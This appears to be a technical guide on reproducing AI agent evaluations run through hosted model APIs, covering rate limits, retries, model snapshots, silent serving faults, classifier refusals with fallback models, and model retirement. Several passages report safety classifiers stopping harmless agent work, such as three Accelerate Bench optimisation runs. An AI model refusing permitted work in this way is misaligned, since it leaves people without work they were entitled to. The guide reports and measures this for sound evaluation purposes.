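# Reproducing agent evaluations run on hosted models: rate limits, retries, model versions and run logs

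## How an agent evaluation depends on a remote model

An agent evaluation tests how well an AI agent carries out tasks. The agent is a language model that works over many steps. It requests a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, then software runs the tool and returns the result for the model to use in the next step. In many evaluations, the model runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google rather than on the evaluator's own computers. The provider sells access through a hosted API, an interface that accepts text over the internet and returns the model's response. Other customers use the same servers at the same time.

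Agent evaluations that run on a hosted model are hard to reproduce because the provider can refuse a request, respond slowly, change which model a name refers to or withdraw the model. Any of these can change the score even if the tasks and the agent's instructions stay the same, and a reader can't tell from the score alone that it happened.

A task consists of a goal and a way to check whether the agent met it, such as fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes. A run is one attempt by the agent at one task. An evaluation consists of many runs, often several per task, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. A grader, usually a program or a second language model, marks each run, and the score is most often the share of runs that succeed. The harness is the software on the evaluator's side that sends the agent's requests to the provider, runs the tools, enforces limits and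 keeps the log. Terms differ across the field. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and divides the harness into one part that operates the agent and another that operates the evaluation. It defines the transcript as the complete record of a run and the outcome as the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, if an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

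### One call from start to finish

A call is one request by the agent for a model response. If the first attempt fails and the harness sends the request again, that is still one call, with two attempts.

After a coding agent lists the files in a folder, for example, the harness assembles the input for the next model call from the instructions, the tool definitions, and the history of the run up to and including the file list. It usually includes all of this in each call because the model itself retains nothing from the previous one.

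The call may then queue inside the harness, which limits how many requests can be in progress at once. Inspect, the open-source harness of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), starts with a limit of 20 per model and by default goes no higher than 100, according to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*. After any wait, the call needs a network connection, either an idle one from a pool or a new one. Connecting can fail for reasons unrelated to the provider. Heavy computation can freeze a harness for seconds at a time, and if the connection deadline expires during the freeze, the connection fails even though the operating system had already completed it. Inspect therefore allows 60 seconds to connect, while most providers' libraries allow 5.

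The provider checks that the key is valid, the request is well formed, and the account has quota left before admitting the request. Quota depends partly on the number of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and the provider can only estimate some of these counts in advance. The provider then sends the admitted request to one of many machines. OpenAI chooses the machine based on current load and the opening tokens of the input, because a machine that recently processed the same opening may still have the intermediate results in a cache and can skip that part of the work.

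The model first processes the input, then produces output tokens one after another. The harness receives the response either whole or as a stream of pieces. The response comes with token counts, a request identifier and, at Anthropic, a field that gives the reason generation stopped. The harness logs the response, runs any tool the model requested, appends the result to the history and makes the next call.

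### How a call can end

Every HTTP response carries a status code. 200 means success, codes in the 400s mostly mean a problem with the request or the account, and codes in the 500s mean a problem at the server. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* and OpenAI's error guide cover the failures. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* covers the ways a model's output can end in a response with code 200, which are easier to miss.

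| Ending | What the provider sends | What reaches the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Complete response | 200 | Text or a tool request; the run continues |
| Throttling | 429, often with a minimum wait in seconds | A rate-limit error; the same request can succeed later |
| Spent budget | Also 429, with a different error code | What looks like a rate-limit error, but retries keep failing until someone raises the limit or the month ends |
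| Server fault or overload | 500 for a fault; for overload, 503 at OpenAI and 529 at Anthropic | A server error |
| Timeout | 504, or nothing if the harness stops waiting first | A timeout error |
| Network failure | Nothing | A connection error with no status code |
| Broken stream | 200, then an error partway through | The beginning of a response |
| Output cut off at its cap | 200, stop reason "max_tokens" | Text that breaks off, perhaps inside a tool request |
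| Context window full | 200, with its own stop reason | Text that breaks off because input and output together filled the model's capacity |
| Refusal | 200, stop reason "refusal" | A normal response that does not do the work |
| Empty response | 200, with the stop reason of a finished turn | Two or three tokens and no content |

Malformed requests also fail, with a 400, and resending them unchanged is useless.

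The error codes are less consistent in practice than in a table. Anthropic sometimes labels a 500 as a timeout. A request can also time out before it reaches the provider. OpenAI notes that an error its dashboard counts as a 499 may appear as a 5xx in the customer's systems, so the provider and the customer can have different records of the same event.

Failures that return a 200 status are more likely to distort a score unnoticed, because a harness that checks only for errors will treat half a tool request or an empty response as the agent's choice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of model developers, found several such cases when it sent the same questions to the same open models through different providers. Some providers returned empty or truncated responses although the output had not reached its cap, and others enforced a lower cap than they advertised.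 Throttled providers' scores also fell substantially, because Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. Epoch AI chose that rule to expose differences between providers, and it normally clears such errors before publishing benchmark results. A harness that marks failed requests wrong by default would apply the same rule without anyone having chosen it.

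When a model call ends badly, the provider is not always at fault. Throttling, overload and network errors are service failures, but a refusal is arguably part of what the evaluation should measure, unless the harness or provider has passed the call to another model. A response cut off at the cap has often hit a limit the evaluator set.

### Rate limits and the token bucket

A rate limit caps how much one account may use a model per unit of time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and exceeding any of them returns a 429 error. On the lowest standard tier, the newest listed model, Claude Fable 5.2, is limited to 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens per minute. The request limit rarely constrains agents. Ten calls a minute with 50,000 uncached input tokens each would use the whole input allowance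 but only 0.25% of the permitted requests.

Anthropic enforces these limits with the token bucket, an algorithm from network engineering. The bucket holds up to a fixed number of units and refills at a steady rate. If it holds as many units as a request needs, the provider removes them and accepts the request; otherwise, it refuses the request. A full bucket therefore allows short bursts, but the long-run rate cannot exceed the refill rate.

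Suppose the limit is 60,000 input tokens per minute. The bucket starts full at 60,000 tokens and refills at 1,000 per second, and a refused request removes no tokens.

| Second | In the bucket | Call | Tokens needed | Result | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | A | 25,000 | Admitted | 35,000 |
| 0 | 35,000 | B | 25,000 | Admitted | 10,000 |
| 0 | 10,000 | C | 25,000 | 429 | 10,000 |
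| 5 | 15,000 | D | 12,000 | Admitted | 3,000 |
| 15 | 13,000 | C again | 25,000 | 429 | 13,000 |
| 27 | 25,000 | C again | 25,000 | Admitted | 0 |

At second 0, call C is 15,000 tokens short, so it needs to wait 15 seconds. The harness retries after exactly 15 seconds, but the call fails again because the smaller call D used some of the tokens at second 5. Under this scheme large calls lose out to small ones, and in an agent evaluation the large calls come from the runs that have gone on longest.

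Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second, so a short burst can exceed the limit even when the total for the minute is below 60. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also refuse requests when traffic grows too fast, even if it is under the per-minute limits. Once traffic reaches a million input tokens per minute, OpenAI advises, as a rule of thumb, raising it by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. An evaluation that launches several hundred runs at once can trigger these restrictions.

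Call D might well belong to someone else. Anthropic applies its limits to the whole organisation, with optional lower limits for parts of it. OpenAI applies them to the organisation and to each project, and Google applies them to the project rather than the individual key. So a second key in the same project adds no capacity, and a colleague's job on the same night can slow an evaluation without appearing in its configuration. Google also states that actual capacity may vary, and Anthropic describes its limits as maximum usage, "not guaranteed minimums".

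Providers also count usage toward their limits differently. Anthropic generally does not count input tokens read from the cache toward the input limit, but OpenAI does. Groq, a provider of open models, exempts cached tokens but subtracts them only after processing, so many large parallel requests can still hit the limit. For output, Anthropic counts the tokens the model generates. OpenAI counts the larger of the request's output cap and an estimate of the request's tokens based on its length, so a high cap can use up quota even when the response is short. OpenAI also counts unsuccessful requests toward the per-minute limit, unlike the bucket in the example.

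### Why agents are more exposed than question-and-answer tests

A question-and-answer benchmark needs one model call per question. A full pass of GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, takes 198 independent calls. Agents make far more calls. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks, with over 2.5 billion tokens of model calls logged, or roughly 115,000 tokens per run.

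An agent run makes its calls in sequence, and the chance that at least one fails grows with the number of calls. If each call fails permanently with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such failure in n calls is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a thousand, that is 0.1% for a single question, about 10% for a run of 100 calls and 39% for a run of 500. The formula gives only a rough estimate because real failures cluster, as when an outage hits many calls together. Still, a failure rate too low to notice on a question-and-answer test can spoil a large share of long runs. Harder tasks tend to need more calls, so they are more likely to be affected.

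Inputs also grow with each call. If the first call sends 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000 to the history, the fiftieth call sends 103,000 tokens, and the fifty calls together send 50 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 2.7 million. With a quota of 500,000 input tokens per minute, the run uses 5.4 minutes' worth if the provider counts cached tokens. If the provider excludes them and every call finds its history in the cache, only the 103,000 new tokens count, about 12 seconds' worth. One provider can therefore throttle an evaluation heavily while another with the same nominal limit hardly throttles it.

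Delays can reduce the benefit of caching. In the case UK AISI describes, Anthropic's cache entries expire after five minutes. If a run's calls are further apart than that, the full history counts against the rate limit again, so throttling that delays calls can lead to more throttling. Epoch AI measured the time to the first output token on four recent models and found that it rose with input length on all of them, proportionally on Claude Sonnet 5 and more than proportionally on GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol. Late calls in a run are therefore the most likely to hit a time limit.

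A failed call is harder to recover from in an agent run than in a question-answering benchmark such as GPQA, where an evaluator can ask the question again later without losing anything. By its fortieth call, an agent may have edited files, started a server and changed a database, with each change based on an earlier response. If call 41 fails, the harness can resend the same history, provided it has not already acted on part of the lost response. But the new response may differ from the lost one, and the rest of the run will follow from it. If the call never succeeds, restarting means rebuilding the environment and paying for the first forty calls again. Silent failures are worse, because the agent continues from the damaged step and the resulting mistakes look like its own.

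### What it means to reproduce a result

People use the word "reproduce" for at least three different achievements, and a hosted model does not allow all of them.

The strictest form of reproduction is an identical transcript, in which every response and every tool call matches. An evaluator cannot count on this with a hosted model. OpenAI states that identical requests "are not guaranteed to produce identical outputs", and this holds even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from the choice of tokens. Longer agent runs are less likely to repeat exactly. If each response had a 99% chance of being identical, a run of 100 calls would repeat in full only about 37% of the time, and after the first difference the agent would be working from a different history. An evaluator can still keep the original transcript so that others can inspect it and grade it again.

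A more useful target is the same score within statistical error, meaning that the two scores differ by no more than chance variation between runs would explain. At a score of about 77% on GPQA-Diamond, for example, independent repeats have a standard error of up to 3 percentage points, and Epoch AI saw results between 74% and 80% from unchanged code. This kind of reproduction is attainable on a hosted model, but only while the provider still serves the same model, and only if both evaluators treat failed calls alike. Evaluators can't safely assume that the model stays the same, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap the weights, the numbers that make up the model, behind an unchanged endpoint without notice. Agreement also doesn't prove that a score is correct, since two evaluations that both count throttled calls as failures on the same overloaded provider may agree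 closely on a number that is too low.

In the loosest sense, reproducing an evaluation means reaching the same conclusion, for instance that one model solves more of the tasks than another. That conclusion can hold under a different provider, a different harness (the agent's software) or a moderate shift in every score, if the original margin was wide enough. The margin needed depends on what changes. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness alone moves results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, so a three-point lead under one harness is weak evidence of which model would lead under another. Once the provider withdraws a model, the stored logs are the only evidence for claims about that particular model. Other evaluators can still use the remaining models to test broader claims, such as that agents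 of a certain design fail on a certain kind of task.

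## Fixing which model answers

A score is evidence about a particular model only if that model produced the responses. The evaluator only partly controls which model answers on a hosted API. The procedure has five steps.

1. Request a snapshot, an identifier that the provider says will keep pointing to one fixed version. Avoid an alias, a name that the provider may point to a newer version later.
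2. Fix the provider, the endpoint and, where there is a choice, the region and the speed tier.
3. Write every generation parameter into the request, even where the default already looks right.
4. Decide whether another model may answer when the requested one refuses, and configure that on every call.
5. On every response, compare the served model (the one that produced the response) with the model requested, and flag the run if they differ.

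The comparison in step 5 needs code in the harness, because a response from a different model otherwise looks perfectly normal.

### Snapshots and aliases

The form of a model's name doesn't show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. Claude models from before the 4.6 generation have a date in their identifier, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version. From the 4.6 generation on, identifiers have no date, and the short name claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself the snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never updates the weights or configuration behind such an identifier and releases any new version under a new one.

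OpenAI's naming is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that snapshots "let you lock in a specific version of the model", then lists the available "snapshots and aliases". The only entry is the undated gpt-6-astra, which isn't labelled as either. OpenAI has changed the model behind an undated name before. According to its *Changelog*, on 13 January 2026 it pointed gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model, to a December 2025 version instead of an October one. An evaluation that used that name before and after the change would have mixed two models. The word "snapshot" doesn't guarantee a fixed model either, since OpenAI also uses it for chat-latest, which it pointed to a different model in June, August, October and November 2026.

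According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the model an alias resolves to can change and depends on the access granted, for customers with approved access to its cybersecurity models. Two laboratories with identical configuration files could therefore be testing different models.

A dated identifier is safer wherever one exists. If the only name is undated and the provider makes no explicit promise about it, the evaluator can at least finish the evaluation within a short period and publish the dates.

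### What can change under a fixed name

A snapshot fixes the weights, but a response also depends on the software that serves them. Anthropic says the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that picks each token from the model's probabilities) can change while the model identifier stays the same. It describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor, though they have sometimes been larger.

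In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded Claude's responses while the model names stayed the same. InfoQ (2025) summarised the company's postmortem:

- A routing error related to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and of Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
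- A compiler bug disturbed the step that selects the most probable next tokens, and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

According to the status notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), Sonnet 4 first gave degraded responses on 5 August, about five weeks before the notice appeared. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September (*Model output quality*, 2025). Anyone who evaluated Sonnet 4 in mid-August would have had no explanation for an odd result.

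As with failed calls, the chance of encountering such a fault grows with the number of calls in an agent run. If the routing error had affected calls independently at its worst rate, 97% of runs with 20 calls would have contained at least one affected response. If it instead persisted within particular conversations, it would have affected fewer runs but more responses in each.

In a more recent case, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 25 September 2026, three days after releasing them. The bug had degraded both models' understanding of images, including in computer use, where an agent works from screenshots. OpenAI advised customers with image inputs to rerun their evaluations. Results from before and after the fix have the same model name but aren't comparable on visual tasks.

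Deliberate speed improvements can also affect results. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights. If that means 1.4 times the speed, an agent that had spent 45 minutes of a one-hour limit waiting for the model would now wait about 32, leaving 13 more minutes for work.

Defaults can also change. In October 2026 OpenAI's Agents API, where OpenAI operates the harness, began running compaction in the background unless the customer turns it off. Compaction shortens a long history so that the run can continue, and its timing can affect what is in the model's context at a given step.

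Numerical precision is the hardest of these to check from outside. A host can store weights with fewer bits per number, a technique called quantisation, which makes a model cheaper to run but slightly changes its outputs. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model identifier, which seems to rule this out for Claude. Anyone can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights, so its precision depends on the host.

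### Providers, routers and regions

Several companies may offer the same model. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* stated in 2025 that Claude models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform, but this doesn't cover the machines that run them. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the faults of 2025 had different symptoms on different platforms, so the same snapshot could work properly on one platform and poorly on another.

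Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms have offered global endpoints, which send each request wherever there is capacity, and regional endpoints, which keep it in one geographic area. A regional endpoint narrows the set of machines that might answer but doesn't identify which one did. On Amazon Bedrock, the choice of endpoint can be part of the model name, as in global.anthropic.claude-fable-5-2, so a log that leaves out the prefix doesn't record that choice.

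Scores for open-weight models vary more. Epoch AI ran GPT-OSS 120B, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2 on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, with four passes per setting and everything else held constant. Scores differed by provider for every model. Providers did noticeably worse with the then-new GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, which Epoch AI attributes to bugs that providers fix in the weeks after a release. This is a problem for evaluators, who most want results when a model is new.

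Four passes over 198 questions give 792 responses. At a score near 77%, the standard error is therefore at most 1.5 percentage points for each provider and 2.1 points for the difference between two providers. In a single comparison, a gap of more than about 4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the gaps came from throttled calls, which counted as wrong answers, so they reflect the host's capacity more than its copy of the model. Others came from the deployment itself, and Epoch AI lists different inference engines (the programs that run the model), outdated chat templates (the formats that turn a conversation into model input), and hardware as possible causes.

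Many evaluators reach these hosts through a router, a service such as OpenRouter that offers many models and hosts behind one interface but adds another layer of software. In Epoch AI's test, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning effort setting from OpenRouter for GPT-OSS, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Every request had specified the right level, so checking the evaluator's configuration would not have revealed the problem.

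An evaluator who uses a router should name a single host and, if the router allows it, forbid switching to another. The evaluator can then compare the model's score on a small benchmark through that host with its score through the developer's API. If the host's score is lower, something in the deployment probably differs. Epoch AI adds that developers' APIs often have weaker data security guarantees than third-party APIs, which matters for tests whose questions must stay secret.

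The choice of endpoint can also affect scores. Many providers accept requests in OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, which makes it easy to swap models but can lose features that a model relies on. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and Chat Completions on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. These are the developers' own figures, but a 23-point gap would change the rankings on most leaderboards.

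### Setting the parameters

If the evaluator doesn't set a parameter, other software supplies a default. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. The provider's defaults also differ between versions of a model. OpenAI set the default reasoning effort to medium for GPT-5, to none for GPT-5.1 and back to medium for GPT-5.5. An evaluator who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 without setting the reasoning effort would have compared a model that reasons before answering with one that doesn't.

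The newest models often don't allow the temperature to be set to zero, which is usually the first step in older advice on reproducibility. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 removed temperature, top_p and top_k for every Claude model, and a request that includes any of them fails with a 400 error. Under earlier API versions, a non-default value fails only on Claude 4.7 and later models and on Claude Mythos Preview. The API version therefore belongs in the configuration alongside the model name.

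The remaining settings to fix are the reasoning effort, output cap, tool definitions, instructions, caching options and speed tier. Reasoning effort probably matters most for agents. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents speed up scientific programs. For two models, the researchers requested maximum effort in the first version of the benchmark and high effort in the second. They also changed the tasks and the platform, and they decline to compare scores across the versions.

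### Detecting a change that nobody announced

An evaluator can test for silent changes by sending a fixed set of prompts before, during and after the evaluation, with the same parameters each time. Comparing the responses word for word doesn't work, since they vary even when nothing has changed.

In 2023 OpenAI introduced a partial remedy by letting customers set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, and including a system fingerprint in each response. OpenAI described the fingerprint as an identifier for the combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration that produced the response, and expected it to change a few times a year. It said that if the seed, parameters and fingerprint all matched, outputs would "mostly be identical". Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, warned that responses could still vary even then. A customer reported in *AI model fingerprints are not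 unique*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that four calls to a single dated model had returned two different fingerprints. A new fingerprint could therefore mean that the provider had changed something or that another group of servers had answered.

That leaves statistics. Suppose that the test prompts have checkable answers and the model normally gets a share p₁ of them right. To detect a fall to p₂ four times out of five, with a false alarm one time in twenty, the evaluator needs roughly this many responses on each side:

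n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 responses before the change and 290 after. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 each time. These figures assume that all responses are independent. Repeating the same prompts removes some of the noise, so somewhat fewer responses may be enough.

Comparing the wording of a model's answers, as well as their correctness, can reveal smaller changes. The evaluator asks for a one-word answer to an open question several hundred times, counts how often each word appears, and measures the distance between the earlier counts and the later ones. A permutation test then shows whether that distance is unusual. For this test, the evaluator pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups many times, and checks how often the random groups differ at least as much as the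 real ones did. Token probabilities would be more informative, because each response would give the probabilities themselves rather than a single sample, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't return them.

Such tests miss many kinds of fault. Short text prompts can't reveal a fault in image encoding, a router that mishandles long inputs or a classifier that has become stricter about security work, so the test set should include some calls that resemble the late steps of a real run. A fault that affects 1% of requests has only a 63% chance of appearing in 100 test calls, and even then it can be detected only if a single bad response is recognisable as bad. The tests will also miss any fault that starts and ends between two of them.

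A baseline can also be faulty from the start. If the image bug in GPT-6 Sol was present at release, a baseline from the first three days would have included its effects, and the later fix would have looked like a departure from normal behavior.

False alarms also accumulate with frequent testing, so it needs a stricter threshold. Daily tests at the one-in-twenty threshold would raise at least one false alarm in 79% of months in which nothing changed.

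Detecting a difference doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI notes that methods exist for detecting quantisation and possibly deployment bugs, but they require a correct local copy of the model, knowledge of the host's inference engine, and access to settings such as the seed. Outsiders don't have a local copy of a closed model, so the realistic response is to check the provider's changelog and incident page, ask its support staff, and repeat the affected runs.

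### When another model answers after a refusal

The provider can also pass a call to a different model from the one the evaluator requested, which is called fallback. With recent Claude models, fallback results from their safety classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and responses for dangerous content.

The classifiers' refusals arrive as successful responses. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. Harmless work can trigger several of these categories. The model can also decline by itself, and *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) reports that both kinds of refusal produce the same stop reason.

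Agent evaluations are likely to trigger the classifiers for two reasons. First, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent with an innocent task can open a file that causes the next call to be refused. The file stays in the history, so the same model will generally refuse the request again if it is resent. Second, some harnesses ask the agent to write its reasoning in a scratchpad before it acts. Anthropic gives this as an example of a prompt that triggers the reasoning category, and it recommends no fallback model for that category, so the evaluator has to change the prompt.

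On the API, fallback is off unless the request turns it on. The evaluator can name up to three models to try in order or accept Anthropic's recommendation for each category. The setting applies to one call at a time, so a harness that builds requests in several places, such as for retries or subagents, must include it in all of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switches models automatically by default. An evaluator who tests the same model through both with default settings is therefore testing it under different fallback rules.

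Suppose an agent's twelfth call to Claude Opus 5.5 includes a file with attack code, and the classifier declines it. If the request permits it, Claude Opus 4.8 answers within the same call. The response lists Opus 4.8 as the model and contains a marker where the switch happened. For about an hour, the API can send later calls in that conversation straight to Opus 4.8. These responses contain no marker because no model declined those calls. The harness can recognise them only from the served model's name and the list of attempts in the usage data.

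Anthropic describes this sticky routing as best-effort and warns that the API may try the requested model again at any time, so a run can switch back to that model partway through.

Sticky routing could also link runs that should be independent. The API stores the decision as a hash of the conversation's opening text and applies it across the whole organisation. If a first call triggers a fallback, a repeat of the same task within the hour might go directly to the fallback model because it starts with identical text.

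The opening event of a stream names the requested model. If the classifier then stops the response partway through, a harness that took the name from that event will have logged the wrong model.

If the fallback model is rate-limited or overloaded, the API returns the refusal without trying it. The same task can therefore end in an answer or a refusal depending on traffic. Anthropic advises customers to have enough quota on the fallback model for the refusals they expect.

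Inspect, UK AISI's harness, has settings for both policies. By default, it treats a refusal as ordinary output. Unless the agent is set to retry, the run stops and usually scores zero, which UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". One option lists fallback models, but Inspect ignores it, with a warning, on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. Another option turns a refusal into an error. Under Inspect's other defaults, the first such error stops the whole evaluation, so an evaluator who wants to count refusals must also set Inspect to continue after errors. If the refusal-to-error option is set for a whole evaluation, it also covers refusals by the model that grades the runs.

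OpenAI treats flagged requests differently. It says that activity its systems judge suspicious can lead to an error with the code "cyber_policy" and a temporary loss of access to the model, possibly for the entire organisation. The error is easier to notice than a refusal inside a successful response, but the loss of access means that one set of security tasks could interrupt every other evaluation on the account. OpenAI also runs extra checks on some cybersecurity and biology requests in the API and in Codex, its coding agent. These checks take time, and the user may see an offer to retry on a faster, possibly less capable model.

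### The stopped runs in Accelerate Bench

Accelerate Bench shows how much the treatment of refusals can matter. Each of its 32 tasks gives the agent a working scientific program and eight hours to make it faster. The score for a task is the fraction of running time saved, or zero if the program no longer works correctly. Liu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code once per task. Anthropic's classifiers stopped three of the runs (PRESTO, VPIC and Graph sparsification) after flagging them as cybersecurity or biology content.

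Claude Code would normally have continued these sessions on Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. But the evaluators used a gateway that sent every request to the model under evaluation, so Claude Code could not switch models and the runs ended. Liu and colleagues counted these runs as failures and reported what results the alternatives would have given.

| Treatment of the three runs | Claude Opus 5.5's score | What the score describes |
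|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 59.4% | The model with its classifiers and without fallback |
| Leave out the three tasks | 65.6% | The model on the 29 tasks where no classifier stopped it |
| Insert Claude Sonnet 5.5's runs | 65.2% | A rough stand-in for the model with fallback |

The choice changes the score by about 6 points. For comparison, repeated evaluations of two other agents on the same benchmark had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points.

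The stopped runs also widen the gap at the top, where Sonnet 5.5 leads with 67.4%, 8.0 points ahead of Opus 5.5. The published figures imply that Sonnet 5.5 averaged about 61% on the three disputed tasks and 68.0% on the other 29, where its lead is only about 2.4 points. Nearly three quarters of the published gap therefore comes from the stopped runs. A reader comparing how well the models optimise programs can reasonably treat the two as close. Someone choosing a model to use without fallback has reason to prefer Sonnet 5.5, although one run per task is thin evidence in either case.

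The 65.2% is less realistic than it looks, because Claude Code would have switched to a different model, and that model would have taken over a half-finished session instead of starting from the original program, as Sonnet 5.5 did.

Liu and colleagues summarise the different rules that other evaluators follow. Vals AI, a company that publishes model benchmarks, runs Claude Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback and reports two results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work: one that includes the fallback's answers and one that counts those tasks as failures. Artificial Analysis, another benchmarking company, scores attempts in its Coding Agent Index the same way whether or not a fallback model completed them. This is defensible because organisations that deploy the product would get the fallback too, but the resulting score reflects a combination of models and is listed under the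 name of only one.

Vals AI's practice is the most useful to readers because it supports both interpretations. It works only if the harness recorded which model served each call. An evaluator who allows fallback should also publish how many runs it affected, since a 6-point difference here came from three of 32 runs.

Liu and colleagues repeat any run that an API failure stops but count a safety stop as a result. That distinction seems right because an overloaded server recovers, whereas the same classifier would probably stop a new attempt at the same task.

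### Retirement and withdrawal

Providers eventually switch models off. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, after which requests fail with a 404 error. OpenAI usually gives at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. These periods are shorter when safety or compliance requires it. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 and o3 shut down on 11 December 2026, six months after the announcement. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 follow on 14 January 2027 with three months' notice, so planning around six months is unwise.

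These retirement schedules are short compared with research projects. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after its snapshot date. The company's own API no longer offers any of the models affected by its faults in the summer of 2025, so researchers can't rerun an evaluation there to check a strange Sonnet 4 score from those weeks.

A model may also remain available after the interface used to call it has changed or closed. When OpenAI closed its Assistants API in August 2026, harnesses built on it stopped working, regardless of which model they called. A script that sets Claude's temperature to zero fails under the newest API version even if the model is still available.

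Governments can force a provider to withdraw a model without notice. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models were unavailable from 12 June until 1 July, which would have interrupted a half-finished evaluation for 19 days, and no deprecation schedule would have warned the evaluator. Before resuming, it makes sense to repeat the fixed test prompts and some of the completed tasks, because the classifiers and serving software may have changed even if the model's name hasn't.

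The harness can look up a model's shutdown date before starting a long evaluation. OpenAI's machine-readable model list includes the date if there is one, and Anthropic publishes a table of earliest retirement dates. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, will stay available until at least 9 November 2027. If a model is about to retire, the most valuable use of its last weeks is to run it and its successor on the same tasks with the same harness. Later researchers can then compare new results with the successor's and know how the successor performed relative to the old model.

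A model can sometimes be used after its developer retires it. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own retirement dates, so the same snapshot may still be available there. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point, but outside researchers can't use the preserved weights until it does. Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that retiring models limits research, among other downsides.

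Without access to the old model, researchers can still regrade the stored transcripts, look for refusals and fallbacks that the original evaluators missed, and recompute the score under another rule. They can also give a newer model the recorded history up to some step and see how it continues, though this tests only the newer model. They can't sample the old model again, so they can't measure how much its score would have varied or how it would have behaved in a different harness.

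Open-weight models largely avoid the problem. An evaluator who saves the weights, the inference engine and its settings can run the same model years later, but needs to provide the hardware. Some evaluators may want to include one such model in every evaluation. If its score stays the same in a later repeat while a hosted model's score changes, the tasks and the harness are less likely to be the cause.

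## Setting concurrency, retries and exponential backoff

The evaluator must choose how many calls the harness may have in progress at once (the concurrency) and what it does when an attempt fails. Too much concurrency leads to throttling, while too little wastes quota and can let cached input expire between a run's calls. These settings can change the score without changing what the model can do, because they affect how long runs take and how many end in a service failure.

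### Calculating capacity

The rate limit and the size of a typical call determine how many calls fit. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each have a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute. If a call uses 40,000 tokens of that limit and takes 15 seconds, then:

calls per minute = 2,000,000 / 40,000 = 50

calls in progress = 50 × 15 / 60 = 12.5

A concurrency of 12 therefore uses nearly the whole quota. At 30, the harness would send calls more than twice as fast as the quota allows, and the provider would reject the excess with 429 errors.

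| Situation | Tokens counted per call | Quota available per minute | Calls per minute | Calls in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40,000 | 2,000,000 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Longer histories | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 20 | 5 |
| A colleague uses half the quota | 40,000 | 1,000,000 | 25 | 6.25 |
| Longer histories and a colleague | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 90% of the input comes from the cache | 4,000 | 2,000,000 | 500 | 125 |

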